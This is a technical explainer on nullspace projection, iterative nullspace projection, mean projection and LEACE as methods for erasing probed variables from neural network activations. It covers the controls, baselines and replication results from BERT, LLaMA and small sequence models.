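# Nullspace projection as a test of whether a probe's signal is independent of simpler decodable content

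## What the test asks and how it is computed

Nullspace projection edits a neural network's internal activity by removing the directions from which a simple classifier can read one variable and leaving the rest in place. Researchers can use it to test whether the signal for a more complicated variable is independent of a simpler one. They remove the simpler variable, then check whether a new classifier can still read the more complicated one.

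Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of small agents that coordinate by sending each other one of seven tokens at each step. Noise in the channel changes about a quarter of the tokens, and each agent receives an echo of the token that actually went out. A simple classifier can tell from an agent's internal state whether noise changed its last message. The state could contain a signal about the agent's own output beyond the output itself. But the state also holds information about the token the agent meant to send and the token that went out, and the classifier may be relying only on those. Wu and Xiao therefore had a reason to test whether the signal is independent of token identity. In this test, whether noise changed the message is the target variable and the identity of the token is the removed variable.

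### Probes, and why an accurate one is not enough

A network's activity at a given point is a list of numbers, and one can treat the list as a vector h in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The agents' state has 128. A linear probe is a classifier that a researcher trains, after the network itself is finished, to predict a variable from h. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write it as

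ŷ = g(W h + b)

where W is a weight matrix with one row per class, b is a list of constants, and g turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With seven tokens and 128 dimensions, W has seven rows and 128 columns. Each row is itself a direction in the space of activations, and a class scores highly when h extends far along its row.

High accuracy shows little more than that the variable is decodable. The probe may be using something that only correlates with the variable; Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Decodability also requires little learning by the network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two hidden numbers through a fixed random map and then through a network with random, untrained weights. At a width of about 100 units, a linear readout recovered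 both numbers almost perfectly. A linear readout can recover nearly any smooth function of the inputs from a wide enough random mixture of them.

Two standard controls for this are to shuffle the training labels, which shows what a probe scores when there is nothing to learn, and to train the classifier on the raw input. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a probing study of language models, uses both, and its raw-input classifier sees only short character sequences from the scenario text. These controls detect a probe that fits noise or a variable that was already plain in the input. They don't settle the agents' case, where the signal is real but may come from other content in the same vector. Testing for that requires removing the other content and checking whether the signal remains.

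### From a trained probe to a projection

The basic version of the removal uses a single trained probe:

1. Train probe A to predict the removed variable from h, and keep its weight matrix W.
2. Factor W by singular value decomposition (SVD) into W = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are mutually perpendicular directions of length one in activation space. The diagonal entries of S, the singular values, give the strength of W's response to each of them.
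3. Keep the columns of V whose singular values are not negligible. Call them V_r, where r is how many there are. They span the row space of W, meaning the directions to which probe A responds.
4. Form the matrix P = I − V_r V_rᵀ, where I is the identity matrix.
5. Replace every activation h with h′ = P h.
6. Train a new probe B for the target variable on the edited vectors, and compare its accuracy with that of a probe for the same variable on the original ones.

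Step 5 subtracts V_r V_rᵀ h, the part of h that lies in the row space. What remains lies in the nullspace of W, the set of directions along which h can move without changing any of probe A's scores. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) points out that this guarantees W P h = 0 for every h. Probe A's scores then equal the constants b, so it predicts the same class for every input.

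If W has a single row w, the SVD is unnecessary and the edit reduces to h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w. With several rows, the SVD is useful because the rows of a trained probe are generally not perpendicular. Subtracting the projection onto each row in turn can then restore part of the component along the first row that an earlier step removed.

A nullspace can contain a lot of information. A network's final linear layer reads h linearly, as probe A does. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) uses the fact that the component of h in the nullspace of that layer's weights does not affect the network's prediction, while a fixed random readout of h can pick up information there.

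For the agents, W has seven rows, so its rank is at most seven and the projection leaves about 121 of the 128 dimensions. Only six directions affect the probe's answer. Softmax converts scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so adding the same amount to all seven scores changes nothing. The average of the seven rows contributes the same amount to every score, so only each row's difference from that average distinguishes the classes. These seven differences sum to zero, so they span at most six dimensions. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, therefore counts K − 1 directions for a probe with K classes. If the training includes a penalty on large weights, the average row shrinks towards zero, the seventh singular value becomes negligible, and step 3 drops it.

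Researchers often rescale each coordinate of h to unit variance before training a probe, which can make the removal ineffective without any visible error. To use the probe's weights on the original activations, they divide each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation, which inflates the weights on coordinates that barely vary. Jiang warns that the resulting direction can point along an axis on which the activations hardly vary, so that deleting it removes very little.

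### Why a new probe is necessary

Step 6 calls for refitting, which means training a new probe from scratch on the edited vectors. The removed variable also needs a refitted probe, because probe A fails after the edit by construction, whether or not the token's identity is gone. Jiang gives a two-coordinate example. Suppose a network stores a binary variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. The projection gives (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate with no loss.

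This happens in real networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed a ten-dimensional subspace associated with language identity from four language models. Probes retrained on the edited activations stayed above 99.7% accuracy at every depth, rank and strength tested. In three of the models, the original probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36%, while deleting ten random directions left it at 100%, so the removal would look clean and specific if only the original probe were tested.

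Leakage is information about the removed variable that a new probe can still find after the edit. A retention score is nearly uninterpretable without a leakage score, because if the token is still readable, a surviving "noise changed it" signal may still depend on the token. Stronger removal methods include iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the steps above until a new probe does no better than the baseline; mean projection, which deletes the directions that join class averages; and LEACE, which computes the smallest edit that prevents every linear probe from recovering the variable.

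Wu and Xiao used separate data to train the probe that defines the projection, to retrain the decoders and to compute the final scores. A decoder that scores well on its own training examples may only have memorised them, which is easy in 121 dimensions.

### Scoring what survives

Retention is the share of the target variable's above-baseline accuracy that outlasts the removal:

retention = (accuracy after − baseline) / (accuracy before − baseline)

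A retention of 1 means that the new probe does as well as the original, and 0 means that it does no better than the baseline. The main difficulty is choosing the baseline. Noise changes a quarter of the agents' messages, so a classifier that always answers "unchanged" is right 75% of the time without using the activation. Random guessing is right half the time. Suppose a probe scores 0.95 before the projection and 0.85 after it. Against a baseline of 0.75, retention is 0.10/0.20, or 50%. Against 0.5, it is 0.35/0.45, or 78%. If the projection removed the signal completely and the new probe always answered "unchanged", retention against the 0.5 baseline would still be 0.25/0.45, or 56%. Wu and Xiao therefore use 0.75 with raw accuracy. They measured a retention of 0.74 on that scale, but they do not interpret it as partial independence. A signal can survive the projection even if the network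 computed it entirely from the removed content, as a three-coordinate example below shows.

Unequal classes also cause the opposite problem, where raw accuracy misses information that is still in the edited vector. Suppose the vector keeps a weak signal that raises the probability of a changed message from 25% to at most 40%. "Unchanged" is still the better answer in every case, so the best possible probe scores exactly 0.75 and retention comes out as zero.

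Balanced accuracy deals with both difficulties. It averages the accuracy within each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. With K classes, a probe that always gives the same answer scores 1/K, which is 0.5 for changed against unchanged and about 0.143 for the seven tokens. If a probe is trained with both classes weighted equally, the weak hint can then raise its score above 0.5. Balanced accuracy also makes scores for the target variable and the removed variable easier to compare, since each baseline depends only on the number of classes.

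A probe trained on a representation with no signal can score differently from even a correct theoretical baseline. When Wu and Xiao probed states that could not yet contain any information about the noise, the probes scored about 0.70, below the 0.75 that a constant answer scores, because they had fitted chance patterns in the training data. This effect can make a retention score negative. Training on shuffled labels measures what a given probe scores on a given dataset when there is no signal to find.

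Deleting any set of directions should also cause some loss. Elazar and colleagues control for this by deleting the same number of randomly chosen directions. This control probably makes little difference when seven directions out of 128 are removed, but a fall in retention after removing a hundred or more means little without it.

### Four things "independent" can mean

The claim that a network represents the target variable independently of the simpler content can mean at least four different things. High retention, no leakage and the right baselines do not necessarily support all of them.

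- The two labels are statistically independent. Knowing one does not help to predict the other. This concerns the data, and a network need not come into it. If the agents seldom choose a particular token on purpose, most instances of it that come through the channel are the work of noise, and the token alone predicts the change.
- Probes read the two variables from non-overlapping directions. This concerns the geometry of the activations at one layer.
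- The network does not compute one variable from the other. This concerns the history of the activation, in earlier layers or at earlier time steps.
- One can change one variable in the running network without changing the other. This concerns what later computation does with the activation.

The nullspace test provides evidence about the claim about directions, but people mostly want to establish the claim about computation. A three-coordinate example shows how much the two claims can differ.

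Suppose an agent can send one of two messages, coded as +1 and −1. Let a be the message it meant to send and b the message that went out. Each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, independently of the other. Their product ab is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. Let the activation be h = (a, b, ab), which can take only four values: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1).

A probe for a puts all its weight on the first coordinate, and a probe for b on the second. Stacking their weights gives a matrix whose row space is the plane of the first two coordinates, so the projection leaves h′ = (0, 0, ab). A new probe predicts the match variable from the third coordinate with no errors. The baseline is 0.5 because matches and mismatches are equally common, so retention is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1.

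Checking h′ for leakage does not reveal the problem either. The match variable ab is statistically independent of a and of b individually, although the two together determine it completely. Given only ab, a and b are each equally likely to take either value, so no decoder, linear or nonlinear, can recover either one from h′ better than chance. The match variable also occupies its own direction. If an earlier layer produced it by multiplying a and b, it is entirely a by-product of them, but the test still gives it a perfect score.

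The result also depends on how one defines probe A's task. Suppose one trains a single four-class probe to predict the pair (a, b), instead of two binary probes. By symmetry, its four weight rows point towards the four activations, which span all three dimensions. The projection then removes all three dimensions, so the new probe for the match variable performs at chance and retention is 0. The activations are the same in both versions, and "remove a and b" is a fair description of each.

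Networks do seem to store products like ab in a coordinate of their own. *Compressed Computation* (2025) starts from the observation that trained models commonly allow a linear readout of the exclusive-or of two input features, which is the match variable with its sign reversed. In a toy network built around the logical AND of its inputs, the exclusive-or of two inputs was linearly readable, but this took weights of up to about 13, compared with no more than 4 for a single input. Ordinary training penalises large weights, so a probe for the single input will tend not to use the exclusive-or direction, and a projection built from that probe will tend not to remove it.

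### Editing a decoder's input and editing a running network

The test as described edits stored activations after the network has run. The researcher removes some directions from each activation and trains a new decoder on the edited vectors. No later layer of the network receives these vectors, so the edit cannot change the network's behaviour. The result shows what a decoder trained on the edited vectors can recover from them.

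In a different experiment, h′ replaces h inside the network and the later layers run on it. Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They passed the edited vectors to its word-prediction layer and measured how its predictions changed. Jiang also deletes subspaces inside small sequence models as they run. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a related method, activation patching, which replaces the part of an activation in a probe's row space with the corresponding part from another input. If the output shifts accordingly, the network uses what is in that subspace.

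The two kinds of experiment can disagree completely. In the earlier example, h = (a, b, ab), the next layer might recompute the match from only the first two coordinates. Deleting a and b in the running network would then destroy its ability to respond to a mismatch. If the next layer instead used only the third coordinate, the same deletion would leave that ability intact. Retention is 1 in both cases. Unchanged behaviour is also ambiguous, as Barez and colleagues note, because the network may hold a second copy of the deleted information or reach the same answer by another route.

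To show that the match variable is separately controllable, one would have to flip the third coordinate while holding a and b fixed, and find that only the responses to a mismatch change. In the example, this means giving the later layers an activation such as (1, 1, −1). The network never produces this activation by itself, so training has not shaped how the later layers respond to it.

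## Part-of-speech information in BERT

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT with a method they call amnesic probing. If BERT uses a grammatical property to predict words, removing that property from its activations as it runs should make its predictions worse.

"Amnesic Probing" tested six properties in BERT: coarse part of speech (12 tags, such as noun and determiner), fine part of speech (45 tags), dependency labels (41 values giving a word's grammatical role), named entities, phrase starts and phrase ends. Linear probes could read all six from the last layer at above-baseline accuracy, but removing them had very different effects on BERT's word predictions. Removing coarse part of speech lowered prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing phrase starts or ends did not lower it, even though a probe read phrase starts with 85% accuracy against a baseline of 59%. Across the six properties,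 probe accuracy showed no correlation with the damage from removal.

These scores are high because the input contained the word BERT had to predict. With the word masked, BERT scored 57.0%, and deleting coarse part-of-speech information lowered this to 33.3%. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". This is roughly what one would expect from losing part of speech, because English has so few conjunctions that the tag nearly determines the word, while the tag "noun" leaves thousands of candidates.

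Elazar and colleagues used two controls. The first is the matched random removal described earlier. Removing coarse part of speech took 264 of the 768 directions, and deleting 264 random directions instead left accuracy at 89.7%. The second control restores the gold labels by attaching a 32-number code for the correct tag to each edited activation and retraining the output layer while the rest of the network stays frozen. If accuracy recovers, the missing tag is enough to explain the loss; otherwise, the projection deleted something else as well. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse part of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, whose removal had taken 738 of the 768 directions.

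### Iterative nullspace projection

These numbers are large because of the removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced INLP in *Null It Out* (2020) to make classifiers fairer. It repeats the one-shot projection until a new classifier does no better than always predicting the most common class. Round i trains a classifier with weights W_i on the activations left by the earlier rounds, then projects those activations onto the nullspace of W_i.

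Each new classifier's directions are perpendicular to all the earlier ones, because the activations no longer vary along a deleted direction. The whole sequence therefore amounts to a single projection,

P = I − (R₀ + R₁ + … + R_m)

where R_i is the projection onto the row space of W_i. With two classes, each round deletes one direction. With K classes it can delete up to K, so 20 rounds on 41 dependency labels can produce 820 directions, more than BERT's activations have dimensions.

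Ravfogel and colleagues first applied INLP to GloVe, which assigns each word a fixed vector. A linear classifier could perfectly separate the 7,500 most male-associated words from the 7,500 most female-associated ones. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, because INLP is designed to remove only what a linear classifier can find. They also used INLP with 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. This roughly halved the difference between men and women in how often a classifier identified their profession correctly, and it lowered the classifier's overall accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

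### Why a probe's weights are the wrong directions to delete

A two-coordinate example shows why INLP needs so many rounds and what harm they do. Let the removed variable S and the target N be independent standard normal variables, and let the activation be h = (S+N, N). Because S and N are independent, a good test should show that N survives completely.

The least-squares probe for S has weights (1, −1), because the first coordinate minus the second is exactly S. The second coordinate contains no information about S by itself. The probe gives it weight only to cancel the N in the first coordinate.

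Deleting the direction (1, −1) subtracts half of S from the first coordinate and adds half of S to the second. Both coordinates then equal (S+2N)/2. This still has a correlation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with S, so a new probe can recover a fifth of the variance of S. INLP therefore runs a second round. The activations now vary only along (1, 1), so the second probe must point in that direction, and deleting it removes N along with the rest of S.

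Measured by the share of variance the probes recover, 80% of N and 20% of S remain after the first round, and none of N remains after the second. A researcher who ran INLP until S was gone would conclude that N depended entirely on S, even though the two are independent.

The right direction to delete is the one along which the activations covary with S. The first coordinate has covariance 1 with S and the second has covariance 0, so this direction is (1, 0). Deleting it leaves (0, N), which contains no S and all of N.

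The least-squares weights are w = C⁻¹c, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations and c is the vector of their covariances with S. The vectors w and c point in the same direction if the coordinates of h are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Real activations don't meet these conditions, and a probe will generally give weight to some coordinates only because they help cancel noise in others.

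### Spectral removal and mean projection

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, delete the covariance directions for a variable with any number of classes. Their method, spectral attribute removal, involves no classifier:

1. Centre the activations hᵢ, and code each label as a vector zᵢ with one entry per class, also centred.
2. Compute the cross-covariance matrix Ω = (1/n) Σ hᵢzᵢᵀ. It has one row per activation coordinate and one column per class.
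3. Factor it by SVD into Ω = U S Vᵀ. The columns of U are directions in activation space, in order of how strongly the activations covary with the labels along them.
4. Delete the first k of them: h′ = (I − U_k U_kᵀ) h.

One-shot projection and spectral removal both use an SVD, but they factor different matrices. One-shot projection factors the weights of a trained probe and deletes the directions the probe uses. In the example, this SVD gives (1, −1)/√2. Spectral removal factors the cross-covariance between activations and labels and deletes the directions along which the activations vary with the labels, which gives (1, 0) in the same example.

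The researcher has to choose k, the number of directions to delete. Shao and colleagues keep deleting directions until the next singular value is smaller than the largest by a chosen factor. If k equals the rank of Ω, no covariance with the labels remains. On the GloVe gender data, deleting one direction left a linear classifier's accuracy at 100%, and deleting a second lowered it to 50.2%. Two classes should need only one direction if the data are centred, so the first direction probably captured the overall mean of the word vectors rather than gender.

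Mean projection reaches the same result by a simpler route. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, take the mean activation of each of two classes, μ₁ and μ₂, and delete the direction between them:

w = μ₁ − μ₂,  h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

With K classes, there are K − 1 independent differences between class means, and the method deletes their span. In the example, splitting S at zero gives two classes with means of about (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0), and the difference between them again points along (1, 0). The covariance between the activations and a 0/1 indicator for a class equals the probability of the class times the difference between its mean and the overall mean. Differences between class means and covariances with class labels therefore span the same directions.

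Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a single mean projection on gendered GloVe vectors lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to get as far. Ravfogel and colleagues had found that 35 rounds of INLP raised the correlation between word-vector similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, and had suggested that gender was interfering with similarity. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that most of the improvement came in rounds 8 to 14, when linear gender information had almost gone. One mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave an average correlation of 0.478, and random projections alone gave 0.447, so INLP's later rounds seem to have worked mostly as random dimension reduction.

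### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved which edits are enough. Take any variable with discrete classes. The following three statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the class can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss function.
- Every class has the same mean activation.
- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with every class label.

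If all class means are equal, no linear predictor can do better than a constant under a convex loss. Replacing each activation with the mean of its class never increases the predictor's average loss, and after that replacement all activations are identical, so the predictor's output is constant. Conversely, if some class means differ, a linear predictor can do better than a constant under cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression.

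A linear edit h′ = Ph + b therefore removes the variable exactly when PΩ = 0, meaning that P deletes every covariance direction. Mean projection and full-rank spectral removal satisfy this condition, but projecting out a probe's weights generally does not. In the example, projecting out (1, −1) turns the covariance direction (1, 0) into (½, ½), not zero.

Many edits satisfy the condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average. It whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then deletes the covariance directions and undoes the whitening. With whitening matrix A = C^(−1/2), mean activation μ, and Q the projection onto the column space of AΩ, the formula is

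h′ = h − A⁻¹QA(h − μ)

For a single numerical variable this reduces to

h′ = h − c · (w·(h − μ)) / (w·c)

where w is the least-squares probe and c is the covariance direction. LEACE thus uses the probe to work out how much to subtract, but subtracts it along the covariance direction. In the example, w·h is exactly S, and LEACE subtracts S from the first coordinate to give (N, N). The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for the edit that gives (0, N). Belrose and colleagues work through a version of this example with coin flips in place of normal variables and get the same two numbers.

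| Removal of S | Edited activation | Variance of S still recoverable | Variance of N still recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (S+N, N) | 100% | 100% |
| One-shot projection | ((S+2N)/2, (S+2N)/2) | 20% | 80% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0% | 0% |
| Mean projection or spectral removal | (0, N) | 0% | 100% |
| LEACE | (N, N) | 0% | 100% |

The last two rows contain the same information in different coordinates. This is true in general because mean projection, full-rank spectral removal and LEACE all send exactly the covariance directions to zero, so an invertible linear map can convert the output of any one into the output of another. A linear probe trained from scratch should then score about the same on all three, apart from effects of regularisation. The choice between them therefore hardly matters for a retention score, but it matters a lot in a running network, where the next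 layer is fixed. A layer that gets its estimate of N from the first coordinate still works on (N, N) but receives only zeros from (0, N).

The theorem's guarantee does not cover accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose activations in class A equal +1 three times in four and −3 otherwise, and those in class B equal −1 three times in four and +3 otherwise. Both classes average zero, so logistic regression learns a weight of zero, but a threshold at zero still classifies 75% of cases correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE as its main removal method, makes a similar point about scores that measure how well a predictor ranks cases. It also describes SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the activations' covariance with the task label, which matters when the target and the removed variable are correlated. For continuous variables such as S, the guarantee applies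 only to squared error.

### Repeating the BERT experiment

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated amnesic probing with three removal methods: INLP, mean projection and LEACE. They tested only dependency labels and both versions of part of speech because they could not obtain the data for the other properties. For these, INLP used 779, 765 and 240 projections in BERT's 768-dimensional space, while mean projection and LEACE used 41, 45 and 12, one for each class. The table gives word-prediction accuracy with the word visible in the input, where unedited BERT scores 94.12%.

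| Property | Method | Directions | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after matched random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | INLP | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82% | 93.71% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.60% | 4.86% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39% | 93.85% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96% | 94.01% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% |
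| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87% | 94.05% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18% | 93.95% |

For dependency labels and fine part of speech, removing random directions lowered BERT's accuracy more than removing the directions INLP chose. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP provides no evidence that BERT uses either property. Mean projection and LEACE do provide such evidence, because they lowered accuracy by 7 to 28 points more than random removal did. They also erased the properties about as thoroughly as INLP, although they remove fewer directions. After either method, a probe for dependency labels scored 14.3%, against a baseline of 11.4% and an original score of about 76%. The results come from a single run, but the gaps are large and also appear when the word is masked. With masking, deleting fine part of speech with LEACE left accuracy at 37.6%, compared with 56.6% after random removal.

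The comparison is somewhat unfair to INLP, though. A set of 779 random directions almost certainly spans the whole 768-dimensional space, so deleting them leaves no information. The control score of 4.67% is presumably what BERT gets from an empty activation. Elazar and colleagues recorded the same 4.67% for masked words after deleting 820 directions, whether the directions came from INLP or were random. INLP's 779 directions overlap more than random ones. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the rank of the activations (the number of independent directions in which they vary) and found that INLP reduced it by 629 from an original 739. INLP therefore left some dimensions that its control removed. The rank figures are only approximate, as they also show mean projection raising the rank by 17 for coarse part of speech, which no projection can do, so the count must depend on a numerical threshold.

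The results for fine part of speech show how fragile this control is. In the original study, INLP stopped after removing 585 directions. Accuracy was then 12.3%, compared with 56.5% after random removal, which suggested that BERT uses the property. In the replication, INLP ran for four more rounds and removed 765 directions in total. Accuracy after INLP hardly changed, but accuracy after random removal fell to 4.9% because only three dimensions were left, which reversed the conclusion.

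### How large the effect is

Even when removing a property hurts performance under all three methods, the size of the effect varies. Deleting coarse part of speech lowers performance by 17 points more than random removal with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Mean projection and LEACE leave the same linear information behind, so the difference between their results probably reflects how well BERT's fixed output layer works with the altered coordinates.

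Belrose and colleagues found a larger gap of this kind. Later layers can rebuild what an edit deletes. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Belrose and colleagues therefore removed part of speech from the input to every layer, fitting each edit after applying the earlier ones. In the language model LLaMA 7B, this raised the loss for predicting the next piece of text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with spectral removal. Random removal left it at 0.69. They conclude that using only spectral removal would have exaggerated the model's reliance on part of speech. LEACE may exaggerate it too, since even the smallest edit that removes a property can disturb others.

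The removal method also affects where in the network a property seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on single layers of BERT, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP reduced the rank by 360 without fully removing the 18 part-of-speech tags, while LEACE removed them with a reduction of only 17.

The gold-label control is meant to detect such side effects. In the replication, putting the labels back after mean projection or LEACE brought accuracy to between 96.6% and 96.8% for all three properties. Putting them back after INLP brought it to 87.1% for dependency labels, 92.2% for fine part of speech and 96.6% for coarse part of speech. INLP had evidently removed information that the labels could not replace.

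A full recovery is weaker evidence than a failed one because the control retrains the output layer, which can repair damage unrelated to the labels. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels to the unedited activations and retraining improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so the fair comparison is with about 97% or 98%, not 94.1%. With masked words, the labels also supply new information, because knowing that a hidden word is a determiner makes it much easier to guess. In the replication, accuracy on masked words rose to between 62% and 67% with the labels, well above the 57% of unedited BERT. A better check would be to retrain the same output layer on the edited activations without labels and see how much of the recovery remains.

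### When random directions are too weak a control

Random removal has the opposite weakness when few directions are removed. Deleting 12 random directions out of 768 removes 1.6% of the activations' variance on average, and in the replication, random removals of 12 to 45 directions never reduced performance by more than half a point. Almost any systematic edit would look harmful by comparison, including one that deletes the wrong property along a high-variance direction.

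Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used a more demanding control. They tested whether BERT chooses the right verb form in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", which requires knowing that "boy" is singular. They used INLP to learn one projection that removes number from nouns and another that removes it from verbs. The noun projection impaired BERT's choice of verb when applied at the subject but not at the verb, and the verb projection showed the opposite pattern. Both projections were learned by the same procedure and target the same property, so general damage from INLP is unlikely to explain the results. The task also requires number information, so a drop in performance is easier to interpret than a drop in general word prediction.

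Amnesic probing can also fail to detect a property that matters. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In their dataset, the second sentence replaces a phrase in the first with a more general, more specific or unrelated one. The correct answer depends only on how the phrases are related and whether the context reverses the inference. "I own a dog" implies "I own an animal", but "I own no animal" implies "I own no dog". One model, a version of RoBERTa, answered 79.8% of cases correctly. Deleting either property with INLP changed this by less than 0.1 percentage points, and deleting both together changed it by 0.3.

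Rozanova and colleagues then used INLP to delete the correct answer itself from the activations. A probe's accuracy at predicting the answer fell from 78% to 41%, but the model's own accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. Another model lost 16.5 points in the same test. They suggest that the activations hold the information redundantly and that INLP deletes too few dimensions when a property has only two or three classes. Redundancy cannot be the whole explanation if the model's final classifier is linear, as they state, because a well-trained linear probe on the same edited activations should then match the classifier's accuracy of about 78%. However, RoBERTa's standard classifier includes a nonlinear layer, so it can probably use traces of the answer that no linear probe finds.

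Either way, the result casts doubt on the conclusion that BERT does not use phrase markers. These markers also have two classes each, and INLP deleted only 36 and 22 directions for them.

Deleting a few random directions never had any effect in these models. Keeping only a few gave erratic results. With three random directions, accuracy sometimes matched the full model's and sometimes was much lower. A single random draw can therefore make a property look irrelevant by luck, so the test needs the spread of results over many draws.

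As an alternative, Rozanova and colleagues propose a "mnestic" test, which reverses the projection. It keeps only the directions that INLP found and deletes everything else:

h′ = (I − P)h = (R₀ + R₁ + … + R_m)h

They added the directions one round at a time and recorded how quickly the model's accuracy returned. With the directions for the correct answer, or for the two properties combined, accuracy rose steeply and much more consistently than with random directions. The directions for the relation between the phrases did almost as well. Those for the context were not clearly better than random ones, although the correct answer depends as much on the context as on the relation.

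The mnestic test can distinguish properties that amnesic probing could not, but it tests whether the kept directions are sufficient for the task rather than whether the intact model needs them. Accuracy eventually recovers as any set of directions grows, so a rapid recovery is informative only when compared with random sets of the same size. The kept directions may also encode other properties that correlate with the one INLP was trained to find.

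## State tracking in small sequence models

Nobody knows how much BERT's word predictions ought to depend on part of speech, so it is hard to say what a given drop in accuracy means. Jiang avoided this problem by training networks on tasks where the answer is itself a single variable that changes with every input symbol:

- **Parity.** The input is a string of ones and zeros. After each symbol, the network outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
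- **Permutation composition.** Each symbol stands for a swap of two out of three objects or a rotation of all three. The network outputs which of the six possible arrangements has resulted.
- **Bracket depth.** The input is a sequence of opening and closing brackets. The network outputs how many are currently open, from 0 to 10.

Most of the networks have four layers and 128-dimensional activations. They include a Transformer, which uses attention to access earlier symbols; two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU; and Mamba and Mamba-2, which carry a state from one symbol to the next. The Transformer and both Mamba models have about 830,000 parameters each. Jiang also fine-tuned three pretrained language models, Mamba-130M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Most networks were trained four times from different random seeds.

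In nearly every small network, a probe can decode the answer almost perfectly from at least one layer. Jiang asked whether the network depends on the information the probe decodes from that layer.

### Refitting after a deletion

To test whether a network uses a variable that a probe can decode, researchers often delete the probe's direction while the network runs and measure the network's accuracy on the task. They take a large drop as evidence that the network depends on the variable, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the variable from the layer.

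Jiang tested this assumption by refitting the probe. At the first layer of the Transformer trained on bracket depth, a new probe scored 1.000 both before and after the deletion. At the last layer of the Mamba trained on parity, it scored 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Deleting the probe's entire row space gave the same result. After one direction was deleted, the new probe stayed within 0.02 of its original score in 58 of 60 cases, which covered 15 combinations of task and architecture with four seeds each. Both exceptions were Mamba networks trained on parity, and only one changed substantially.

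The earlier example of a variable stored twice, h = (y, y), shows why the drop in task accuracy is then uninformative. If the later layers read the deleted copy, the network fails even though y is still available. If they read the other copy, the network is unharmed even though it depends on y completely. Jiang observed both patterns. On bracket depth, deleting one direction reduced the small networks' task accuracy by close to a third but did not reduce the refitted probe's accuracy. On parity, deletion could leave both accuracies intact.

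A large language model's behaviour can also change when the supposedly removed variable is still readable. *Beyond Accuracy* found that retrained probes could still identify the language after its subspace was removed. It also edited such subspaces while Qwen2.5-7B solved maths problems in eleven languages. One edit raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8% but reduced the share of answers in the language of the question from 99.8% to 80.6%. Changing the worked examples in the prompt to English or Chinese, without editing the activations, gave similar gains in accuracy but reduced that share even more.

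### Erasing the variable while the network runs

Jiang therefore used INLP to collect directions until a new probe fell to chance or the count reached a limit, which was 100 for the small networks. The experiment then deletes all of these directions at one layer during the forward pass and measures the damage as

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

This is one minus the retention score, but with the network's own accuracy in place of a probe's.

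Erasing a direction from stored activations can't show whether the language model uses that direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) deleted a learned direction that predicts whether a language model's answer is correct. In five models, a classifier's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones then fell to chance. The study describes this as confirming that the subspace is necessary, but the test shows only that it is necessary for that classifier.

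The table gives Jiang's relative drops for three of the small architectures. The second number in each cell is the drop after deleting a random subspace of the same size.

| Task | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.00 |
| Permutation composition | 0.97 / 0.04 | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.02 |
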